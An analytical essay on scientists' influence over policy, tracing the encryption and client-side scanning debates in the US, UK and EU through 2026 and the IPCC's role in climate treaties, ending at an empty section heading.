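In September 2014 Apple released an iPhone operating system that locked a phone's contents with a key the company did not have, so it could no longer unlock a customer's phone for the police, even if a judge ordered it to. Two months later WhatsApp began introducing end-to-end encryption, and by April 2016 all of its billion users had it. The FBI had predicted this problem in the 1990s, and American and European police now asked their governments to act.

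An ordinary email or messaging service encrypts a message on its way to the company's computers, decrypts it there and encrypts it again before sending it to the recipient. The company can therefore read the message, search it and give a copy to police who have a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys needed to decrypt the message, so the company can tell police who wrote to whom and when, but not what they wrote.

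In October 2014 the FBI's director, James Comey, said that investigators were "going dark". He asked Congress to expand a 1994 law, which requires telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks, to cover newer services. Specialists use the term "exceptional access" for any built-in means for the authorities to read otherwise encrypted data. Key escrow, the policy behind the Clipper chip, was one form of it.

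### Keys Under Doormats

In July 2015 fifteen computer security specialists published *Keys Under Doormats*. Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and several others in the group had criticised key recovery in 1997. The paper argued that exceptional access would do more damage than it would have in 1997, because so much more now depended on networked computers.

"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) begins with a practice called forward secrecy. A modern messaging app makes new keys for each conversation, or even each message, and deletes them after use, so a thief who breaks into a phone or server today cannot decrypt messages intercepted last year. To give the police old messages, someone would have to keep a key that opens them, and a single theft could then expose years of correspondence. Many systems also use the same key to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who held that key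 for the police could forge messages as well as read them.

Giving police access would also make systems more complicated, and more complicated systems have more flaws. The group cited Greece, where intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. When the NSA tested telephone switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one.

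The group repeated the 1997 warning that stored keys would attract thieves. Hackers had just stolen millions of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, which made it hard to argue that a federal agency would keep the keys safe. Finally, an app made in one country has users in many others. If the FBI could demand access, the Chinese police could too, and nobody had explained how a company should decide which governments to obey.

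These arguments concern degrees of risk and do not prove that every possible scheme would be too dangerous. Apple and Google already guard keys that can install new software on hundreds of millions of phones, which is arguably a greater power than reading one suspect's messages. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed guarding a key for unlocking seized phones in much the same way. Critics answered that a company rarely uses its update keys but would have to unlock phones for the police thousands of times a year, and each request would be a chance for a mistake or a bribe. The 2015 group had asked law enforcement for a detailed design that others could test, but the FBI did not produce one.

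### Obama's decision not to legislate

On 8 October 2015, three months after the paper appeared, Comey told a Senate committee that the administration would not seek legislation for the time being. The New York Times reported that officials had concluded they could not give the American police access to encrypted messages without also giving it to China, Russia and criminals, which was almost exactly what the specialists had argued.

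Other evidence suggests a more political calculation. In September The Washington Post had published leaked documents from the internal debate. In one, Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the intelligence agencies, wrote that Congress was very hostile to a law giving police access to encrypted messages, but that this could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption had hindered the police. He advised keeping options open. Apple and other companies were lobbying hard on the same side as the cryptographers, and after Snowden's disclosures they could plausibly say that foreign customers distrusted American products.

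Obama does not seem to have been persuaded. In March 2016 he warned an audience of technologists against an absolutist view, and said he expected the answer to be a system with strong encryption and a well-guarded key that very few people could use. The group had argued at length in its paper that nobody knew how to build such a system. The paper probably helped officials who already opposed a law, but Congress was unwilling to pass one, so the administration would most likely have held back anyway.

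After two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI obtained an iPhone used by one of them. At the FBI's request, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the phone's passcode. Without those limits, a computer making a guess about every 80 milliseconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes. Apple refused, and in March 2016, a day before the hearing, the government announced that an outside party had found another way in. The dispute ended without a decision on whether courts could compel a company to weaken its own product. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that poor communication inside the FBI had delayed the search for an alternative.

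### Scanning before encryption

Client-side scanning seemed to avoid the dispute over police access to encrypted messages. Software on the user's device checks a picture or message before encrypting it, so no third party needs a decryption key.

Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021, for photographs that customers were about to store on iCloud. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each picture, designed to stay the same if someone resized or slightly altered the picture, and compare it with those of known child abuse images. Apple would see nothing until an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then look at those pictures and report the user if they confirmed the matches.

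Apple's tests had produced three false matches in 100 million innocent pictures, and to be safe the company assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would expect 0.1 false matches, so accidentally reaching the 30 needed to flag an account was almost impossible. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion a year. But this calculation covered only accidental matches, and within two weeks researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's phones and made harmless-looking pictures that matched the fingerprints of different ones. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data.

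Fourteen specialists, again including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, set out the general case against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (October 2021). Software on a phone can search files that the owner never sends to anyone, and a small change of settings could extend the search from uploaded photographs to everything else. The owner cannot check which images the fingerprints on the list represent, so a government could order a company to add political ones. Criminals would have their own copy of the scanner and could alter their pictures until they passed. The anoni.net community (2026), in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*, summarises the group's view of such scanning as bulk interception spread across every device.

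The most detailed reply came from two British officials, Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, who headed codebreaking research at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2018 they had suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's conversation. Cryptographers objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was listening. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), written in their own names, they argued that people had been debating online child abuse as if it were one problem. They described several kinds of offence and looked for a suitable tool for each. For grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sex, software on the child's phone might warn the child without reporting anything. For known abuse images, child-protection groups in several countries could each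 be required to approve every entry on the list of images to be detected, so that no single government could add a picture of a dissident.

"Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms" (2022), by Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of the situations it considered. Its proposed safeguards are a good answer to the complaint about secret lists and deserved more attention than they got. The paper is weaker on what happens later, because a safeguard that depends on the provider's rules lasts only until a government changes the law, and by then the scanner is on every phone.

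### False alarms among billions of messages

WhatsApp alone carries about 100 billion messages a day. To illustrate the scale, suppose that one message in 100 contains a picture to check, that one picture in 100,000 shows abuse, and that a detector finds 90% of those. It would check a billion pictures a day and correctly flag 9,000. The number of innocent pictures it flagged would depend on its false-positive rate.

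| Innocent pictures wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 90% |

At the highest error rate, reviewing each alarm for one minute would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day, every day, and most of the pictures they looked at would be innocent. At the lowest error rate, a small office could do the work.

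The bottom row is roughly what Apple assumed for matching known abuse images, and it supports the view of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images. The IWF calls this technology effective, privacy-preserving and already in use, according to the anoni.net community. New images and grooming are much harder to detect, because software has to judge the content instead of comparing it with a list. The scientists who wrote to European governments in September 2025 said that no algorithm could find unknown abuse images without many errors, according to Breyer in *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

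### Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages, or to do its best to develop technology that can. Nearly 70 security researchers in Britain signed a letter against the measure in July 2023. The encrypted messaging services WhatsApp and Signal said they would rather leave Britain than comply.

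In September 2023, as the bill neared its final vote, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would use the power only where it was "technically feasible". Statewatch's *Statement to EU countries* called this a concession that the clauses would probably never take effect. The government said its policy had not changed, and it kept the power in the Act. Accreditation depends on how accurately a tool detects abuse, so a very accurate scanner could in principle qualify even if it made phones less secure. The researchers had given the reason for the delay, but the threat to withdraw services used by tens of millions of voters probably made it urgent.

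The government used a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, against Apple. In January 2025 it secretly ordered the company to provide access to data that customers anywhere in the world had protected with the optional encryption it introduced in 2022. The Act forbids a company to reveal such an order, and the public learned of it from The Washington Post in February. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain and appealed against the order. In April a tribunal refused to keep the whole case secret.

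In August Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a second order, limited to British users. Cryptographers had made their usual objections in public, but they had no opportunity to advise on an order that the government did not officially acknowledge. Pressure from Washington appears to have protected Americans, but British users, whose data was exposed to the same technical risk, had no foreign government to intervene for them.

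### The European proposal and the scientists' letters

The European Commission proposed a law against online child sexual abuse on 11 May 2022. The proposal, which critics call "Chat Control", would have let authorities force companies to scan their users' messages. ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) objected the next day that this included end-to-end encrypted services.

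Scientists began organising open letters in 2023. *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns* (Troncoso and Preneel, 2023) reports that more than 300 researchers from 32 countries signed the July letter and that the total later passed 450. Troncoso and Preneel complained that Ylva Johansson, the commissioner in charge, had answered claims they never made. Supporters also wrote letters. WAVE's *Leading experts from around the world urge support for the EU Regulation* introduces one with 169 signatories from over 30 countries, who pointed out that offenders use these services to exchange images and groom children.

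The Parliament adopted its position in November 2023. Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse* explains that this position kept compulsory scanning, but only by court order and against users already linked to abuse material. The Parliament also excluded end-to-end encrypted services, which the Internet Society's *Joint Statement on the dangers of the May 2024 Council compromise* welcomed.

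The member states, which decide through the Council, could not agree. Scientists wrote again in 2024 to oppose a draft that would have required client-side scanning. They wrote once more in September 2025, after Denmark, then chairing the Council, had narrowed compulsory scanning to images and web addresses. heise online's *400 scientists speak out against chat control* reported about 400 signatories from 33 countries, and the total soon passed 500. The signatories wrote that detection on the device "inherently undermines the protections that end‑to‑end encryption is designed to guarantee", however engineers built it.

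Germany then came out against scanning the messages of people who were under no suspicion, and Denmark dropped compulsory scanning. In a leaked German report, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), the Commission thanks those who had tried to achieve "a different and better outcome". The ambassadors approved the weaker text later that month. According to Particle.news' *EU Backs Mandate for Child Abuse Online Law, Drops Mandatory Chat Scans*, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Poland voted against, Italy abstained, and Germany's support was decisive. A proposal needs the support of countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The four countries that withheld support have about 28%. With Germany, they would have had about 46%, enough to block the proposal.

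### The regulation of July 2026

EU privacy law normally forbids companies to inspect private messages, so even voluntary scanning needs an exemption. A temporary exemption had been in place since 2021. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* records that the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026. The exemption lapsed on 3 April.

Child-protection groups and the police were alarmed. The IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned of consequences "from day one" and asked for a permanent law allowing voluntary detection, not for compulsory scanning. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of the EU's police agency shared this concern. The groups and the police had a strong point, since most reports to the police come from companies that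 scan, and counts of false alarms leave out victims whom nobody reports.

The Council tried again, and on 9 July the Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the exemption. The rejection failed because at that stage it needed a majority of all members, about 360 votes. An amendment did reach that threshold. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records that it excluded end-to-end encrypted communications from the exemption. More members therefore supported protecting encryption than ending the scanning of other communications.

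The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), does not apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" place client-side scanning outside the exemption too, because the phone scans a message just before encrypting it.

Companies may still scan other messages, except audio, until 3 April 2028. They must keep errors as low as possible and publish their false-alarm figures. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as companies that scan.

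The member states approved the text on 23 July, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining. In a statement printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026), France called the exclusion very broad. France also objected to deciding before a Commission expert group on encryption had reported, which it expected in November.

### The talks of December 2026

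Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, but they still disagreed about the rest. According to the anoni.net community's summary of a leaked German cable of 18 November, at least nine countries wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament would accept only searches for known images, aimed at particular users and approved in advance. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control 2* that the Council's negotiators had no mandate to accept that model for private messages.

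On 1 December a leak showed that Ireland, now chairing the Council, had proposed removing the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on users' devices. The same day Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, announced another open letter, in which nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning (Breyer 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*).

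The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate. That afternoon, Reuter reported no agreement on the main points and thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish on 8 December as planned.

### What the scientists changed

The letters could have influenced the Parliament, since the first came four months before it excluded encrypted services and its position closely matched what they had asked for. But there were several other reasons for the change in policy. The Council's own lawyers had warned in 2023 that general scanning might violate fundamental rights, and in February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that would have weakened encryption for every user. Germany's votes did more than any letter to end compulsory scanning in the Council. German ministers may have listened to the scientists, but they were also facing large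 public protests.

Industry wanted much the same outcome. Companies signed DOT Europe's *Joint industry call for protecting encryption in the Child Sexual Abuse Regulation* (2024), and the July regulation suits the largest of them well because they can keep encryption where they offer it and continue scanning elsewhere.

The best sign of the scientists' own influence is the wording about messages that "will be" encrypted. European politicians had long promised not to weaken encryption. The preamble to the 2026 regulation includes the warning that "any weakening of encryption could potentially be abused by malicious third parties", but so did the 2021 version. A government can make that promise and still require scanning just before messages are encrypted. Showing that this defeats the purpose of encryption took a technical argument, which the specialists had been making since 2021. Without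 them, the Parliament would probably still have protected encryption in some form, but might well have allowed scanning before encryption.

The scientists had much less effect on the rules for messages without end-to-end encryption. Scanning these messages creates no new security weakness in anyone's phone, so the scientists could not use their strongest argument. They could still object to false alarms, but the 2026 regulation's main safeguards against these, human checks and published error rates, were already in the 2021 version, two years before the first letter. Cryptographers also have no special authority on whether finding abused children justifies the remaining errors and the loss of privacy. This time they had no help from the big technology companies, several of which already scan these messages and want scanning to stay legal.

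## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the climate treaties, 1988–2026

Climate scientists have had a direct channel to governments since 1988 through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whereas the researchers who wrote to European governments about encryption had no official role and no guarantee of a hearing. The IPCC's 195 member governments take part in producing its reports, and a government that has approved a finding cannot easily disown it later. But taking part also lets governments bargain over the wording and, since 2024, over when the next reports should appear.

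### Why governments wanted their own panel

In October 1985 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria. They concluded that the first half of the 21st century could bring a greater rise in global temperature than any in human history, and urged governments to start thinking about policy and perhaps a treaty. The meeting's sponsors, two UN agencies and an international council of scientific unions, then set up a small Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which had no government members and little money.

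According to Shardul Agrawala's 1998 article in *Climatic Change*, the head of the UN Environment Programme, Mostafa Tolba, wanted a climate treaty and pressed the American government to support one. The Environmental Protection Agency was sympathetic, but the Department of Energy thought the science too uncertain and distrusted the Villach conclusions because scientists without a government mandate had written them. The compromise was an assessment run by governments, which would give officials who wanted a treaty an authoritative basis for it and give the others time and some control. The historian Spencer Weart adds that conservatives in the Reagan administration feared what independent scientists might say.

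Poorer countries had a different reason to prefer an intergovernmental panel. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became its first chairman, argued that many of them would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and officials had taken part in it.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the panel in 1988. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed it and asked for recommendations, including "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate" (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025, *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*). The early IPCC therefore had to propose policy as well as assess science. After its first report, governments moved the drafting of policy to a separate negotiating committee. The panel's rules now require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy" (Keating,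 2026, *Q&A*).

### The making of a report

Hundreds of unpaid authors assess thousands of published papers for each round of reports, which takes five to eight years. They work in three groups, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (ways to reduce emissions). Hughes and colleagues note that the designers of later panels, including one on AI, have treated the procedure as a model.

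Governments first agree a report's outline, which determines what its authors may cover. In 2025 they settled the outline of a report on measuring carbon removal only by dropping a chapter on taking carbon dioxide directly out of seas, lakes and rivers. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025) reports that Saudi Arabia wanted the report to cover every technique that experts recognised, while Antigua and Barbuda, France and Germany doubted that the marine techniques were effective or safe. Here, countries that usually press the IPCC to produce more wanted a narrower report.

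Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. Two co-chairs lead each working group, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Of the authors now writing the seventh mitigation report, 52% come from developing countries and 59% have never written for the IPCC before.

Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the final draft. The authors must answer every comment in writing. The physical science report of 2021 had 234 authors, who answered 78,007 comments.

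Finally, government delegates and leading authors meet to approve the Summary for Policymakers, the short part that most officials read. A chair puts each sentence on a screen, and the meeting moves on only when nobody objects. Delegates can delete or reword a sentence, but they cannot add a claim the chapters do not support, and the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without editing them. After the three working groups finish, the panel approves the summary of a synthesis report in the same way.

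These sessions are slow, and the one in 2023 ended two days late. Quartz reported that Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal at the meeting to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. China tried to remove the finding that emissions had to fall by two-thirds in 12 years to keep warming to 1.5°C, although it accepted the same numbers in a chart.

### What "likely" means

Since 2001 IPCC authors have given certain everyday words fixed probabilities. The current scale includes these:

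| Term | Probability that the statement is true |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

When authors cannot estimate a probability, they rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees.

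The scale shows how the IPCC's judgement about the cause of recent warming changed. The Third Assessment Report, in 2001, called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The Fourth, in 2007, called this "very likely", and the Fifth, in 2013, called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the main cause. The largest chance of error these terms allowed for fell from about one in three in 2001 to one in twenty in 2013. The Sixth Assessment Report, in 2021, dropped the probability and called it unequivocal that humans had warmed the planet.

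Even a well-calibrated report will contain some mistakes. If seven independent findings each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Readers also tend to misjudge the terms the IPCC uses for probability. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed that people reading sentences from an IPCC report took "very likely" to mean a probability much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

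### Berlin, April 2014

The session that approved the 2014 mitigation summary cut an unusually large amount from the authors' draft. The draft had included figures showing emissions for four groups of countries, sorted by income. Emissions had grown most in upper-middle-income countries, which included China. But the median for high-income countries was still 13 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person a year, about nine times the 1.4 tonnes for low-income countries.

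The 1992 climate convention gives extra duties to a fixed list of developed countries. Several large developing countries feared that grouping countries by income instead could open the way to new obligations for the richer among them. The delegates could not agree, so they removed the figures that grouped countries by income and the accompanying text. The same material stayed in the chapters and in a longer Technical Summary.

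The section on international agreements lost even more. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter it summarized, published an open letter two weeks later. He wrote that delegates had deleted almost 75% of the section because they would approve only text that made no government uncomfortable. Many of them also negotiated climate treaties for their countries and would not accept any sentence that might weaken their position. Stavins suggested calling the result a summary by policymakers. He still thought highly of the underlying report.

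Other authors debated the episode in *Science* that July. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi regretted the loss of information that governments needed, and wanted better ways of classifying countries. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha answered that no classification is politically neutral, and that the report's authors should have expected the objection and shown the data in several ways. Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the mitigation group, and his colleague Jan Minx defended the approval process. They compared the scientists to mapmakers and the governments to navigators, and thought they had to work together because facts and values are hard to separate in this field.

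Dubash and his colleagues were right about the figures, because where "upper-middle" income begins is a matter of judgment. Their argument is a weaker defence of the cuts to Stavins's section, where much of the deleted text explained how existing agreements worked. The deletions made the summary less useful to a minister who would never read the chapters, though they did not make it false.

### The 1990 report and the climate convention

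The IPCC published its First Assessment Report in 1990, before governments began to negotiate a climate treaty. The report stated with certainty that human activity was adding greenhouse gases to the air. It predicted warming of about 0.3°C a decade if nothing changed, and calculated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall immediately by more than 60% to hold the gas's concentration steady. It also warned that observations were unlikely to provide unequivocal proof of the enhanced greenhouse effect for a decade or more.

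On 25 May 1990, as the panel's physical science group finished its work, Margaret Thatcher, a chemist by training, said Britain would return its carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by 2005 if other countries did their part. In December the UN General Assembly opened treaty talks. According to Hughes and colleagues, the panel's report served as the common scientific basis for those talks. More than 150 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992.

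The convention only partly matched the report. Its objective was to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but developed countries only had to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, because President George H. W. Bush refused binding targets. Governments would probably have agreed on a convention of some kind without the IPCC. They had asked what one might contain in 1988, before the panel had written anything, and they could copy a recent treaty on the ozone layer. The report more plausibly affected how quickly they acted and how many of them joined, since countries with very different interests could start from the same account of the problem.

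### "Discernible human influence"

In November 1995 delegates and scientists met in Madrid to approve the summary of the second physical science report. The most disputed question was whether human activity had already changed the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected to strong wording, and the participants considered a series of adjectives before settling on the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

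Ben Santer, a climate scientist at the Livermore laboratory, had led the chapter behind that sentence. After the Madrid meeting, he revised the chapter to address comments from governments and other reviewers and make it consistent with the summary. He removed several cautious passages, including one stating that no study had yet shown clear evidence of the specific effect of greenhouse gases.

The Global Climate Coalition, a group of fossil fuel and manufacturing companies, accused Santer of "scientific cleansing". In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz, who had not been in Madrid, chaired an institute he had helped to found in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile defence programme. Santer replied in the same newspaper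 with some 40 colleagues, who confirmed that he had followed the panel's procedures. Years later *The New York Times* obtained a 1995 document in which the coalition's own technical advisers had told it that the basic science of human-caused warming could not be denied.

Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider studied the affair in 2001 and concluded that Santer had acted properly but that the rules on late changes were vague. The chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. In 1999 the panel tightened its procedures and added review editors, who check how authors respond to comments.

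The sentence reached governments despite the attack. In July 1996 the American negotiator Timothy Wirth cited the IPCC's findings when he announced that the United States would support binding targets, and the Kyoto Protocol set such targets for developed countries in December 1997. But the Clinton administration had already been moving toward binding targets. Months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and Clinton never submitted the protocol for a vote.

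### The glacier error and the 2010 review

The IPCC made a serious mistake in 2007, when the Asia chapter of its impacts report put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 as "very high". No glaciologist had calculated this. The claim came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine interview. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick cannot melt that fast. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in the report.

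Late in 2009 the Indian government published a paper by a geologist who saw no sign of such rapid melting. Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel admitted that the date was wrong. The claim had never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers, and the error changed none of the main conclusions, but the claim had included a calibrated term that implied careful judgement.

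The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's methods. A committee chaired by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton, reported in August 2010. It thought the assessment process had been successful overall, but found that the panel's management had not kept up with its growth. It also criticised the working group on impacts for giving high confidence to statements with little evidence. The committee recommended an executive committee, shorter terms for leaders, stricter handling of sources outside scientific journals, and a policy on conflicts of interest, which the panel had never had. The IPCC adopted most of this, along with a procedure for correcting errors, but did not appoint the executive director the committee wanted.

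### The report on 1.5°C and the net-zero pledges

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating notes that analysts credit the fifth round of IPCC reports with informing that goal. Small island states had fought for the 1.5°C limit, but scientists had published little on how to meet it. The Paris conference therefore asked the IPCC for a special report, which governments approved in October 2018.

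*Global Warming of 1.5°C*, the IPCC's 2018 special report, projected considerably more harm at 2°C of warming than at 1.5°C. Coral reefs, for example, were projected to shrink by 70 to 90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. Because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long, warming depends on the total amount people have emitted. The report estimated that, from 2018 on, the world could emit about 580 billion tonnes more and keep an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the existing rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last about 14 years.

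A rough calculation shows where the target date came from. Suppose annual emissions fall steadily from 42 to 21 billion tonnes between 2018 and 2030, and then to zero by 2050. Total emissions would be

(42 + 21) / 2 × 12 + 21 / 2 × 20 = 378 + 210 = 588 billion tonnes

which is almost exactly the amount available. The authors' models gave much the same answer. Emissions had to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, meaning that people would remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they put in.

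The clearest evidence of the report's influence comes from Britain. A week after it appeared, ministers asked their statutory advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, whether to revise the target of an 80% cut in emissions by 2050. The committee drew heavily on the IPCC's work and in May 2019 recommended net zero by 2050. Parliament made it law in June. The European Union adopted the same date that December, and China promised in 2020 to reach net zero before 2060. By the end of 2021, countries with net-zero targets accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the world economy.

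Governments had begun to adopt the goal of net zero before the 2018 report. Sweden had legislated for it in 2017, and the Paris Agreement had called for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Falling prices for solar and wind power and mass protests by schoolchildren also made net-zero pledges easier to give. But the report supplied a date for reaching net zero, and the protesters often quoted the report. At the climate conference of December 2018, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States blocked a text that would have "welcomed" it.

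Emissions have kept rising. The IPCC's sixth mitigation report, in 2022, put annual greenhouse gas emissions at 59 billion tonnes in 2019, up from 38 billion in 1990. Growth had slowed from 2.1% a year in the 2000s to 1.3% in the 2010s. The report also cited an estimate that without climate laws, emissions in 2016 would have been about 5.9 billion tonnes higher. Even if that is right, the IPCC deserves only part of the credit for the laws.

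The IPCC summary that governments approved in March 2023 opens with the admission that emissions "have continued to increase" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)*, 2023). By October 2026 a temporary breach of the 1.5°C limit had become "inevitable" (Carbon Brief, *DeBriefed 23 October 2026*, 2026). *COP31 Ends in Deadlock, Leaving Ethiopia To Pick up the Pieces* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the annual UN climate conference ended the next month without an overall decision.

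### Why the ozone scientists met less resistance

Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Robert Watson of NASA organised an international assessment in the mid-1980s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, before scientists had established what was causing the newly discovered hole over Antarctica. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

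The industries and costs involved explain the difference between ozone and climate policy better than the fact that governments do not approve the ozone assessments line by line. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes. Reagan's economic advisers calculated that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than a ban would cost. Climate scientists were asking governments to replace the fuels that supplied more than 80% of the world's energy, and the countries that sold those fuels belonged to the panel.

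The way governments organised the advice still deserves some of the credit. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the political scientist Edward Parson stresses the technical panels set up under the Montreal Protocol, in which industry engineers worked out which uses of CFCs they could give up and how soon. Each time the engineers found more uses they could give up, negotiators tightened the limits.

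### The dispute over the seventh report

The IPCC's seventh assessment cycle began in July 2023, and governments soon agreed that its synthesis report should appear in 2029. By October 2026 they had failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the three working groups should publish their reports. The panel decides by consensus, so a majority cannot impose a date. Earlier timetables had caused little trouble.

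The argument is about the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The second stocktake is due to finish at the UN climate conference in November 2028 (COP33) and should guide the next national targets. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports by then, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time.

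Supporters of the earlier date argue that governments should have the latest science when they take stock. The Netherlands told the March 2026 session in Bangkok that late reports would be much less relevant to policy, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Vanuatu said delay would deprive countries of information before important meetings. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that a cycle of about six and a half years was no shorter than the last two.

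The other side replies that authors have less than three years to do the work, because the panel chose them only in August 2025. India has made the most detailed case, which Bomzan (2026) sets out in *IPCC's AR7 Timeline Impasse Persists over 'Science' versus 'Politics' Divide*, written for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. India doesn't want governments to have to review two reports back to back or review any during UN climate talks, and it wants authors to have enough time to absorb the comments. Kenya calls a slower timetable a "great equaliser" for scientists in poorer countries, and China also stresses their limited capacity. Saudi Arabia objects to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group", and Russia says that linking the IPCC's work to the climate talks would send a "negative signal".

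India also argues that IPCC cycles and stocktakes can never stay aligned, because stocktakes come every five years and IPCC cycles usually last longer. Even if this cycle's reports came out very early, the next cycle's would be too late for the third stocktake. This is a good argument for changing the system, but it does not explain why governments should miss the one date they could still meet.

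The concern about capacity is real, but the countries with the least capacity mostly support the faster timetable. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the 2025 session in Lima for the Quaker UN Office, told Carbon Brief that the governments blocking agreement had "serious and genuine concerns" about fairness in climate modelling. She suspected that some of their complaints about timing hid reasons they would not give in public. Lisa Schipper, a former IPCC author, called the refusal to set a deadline a tactic for playing down climate science. Major oil and gas exporters have an obvious interest in a weaker stocktake, but Kenya's motives are harder to explain that way.

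### The American withdrawal

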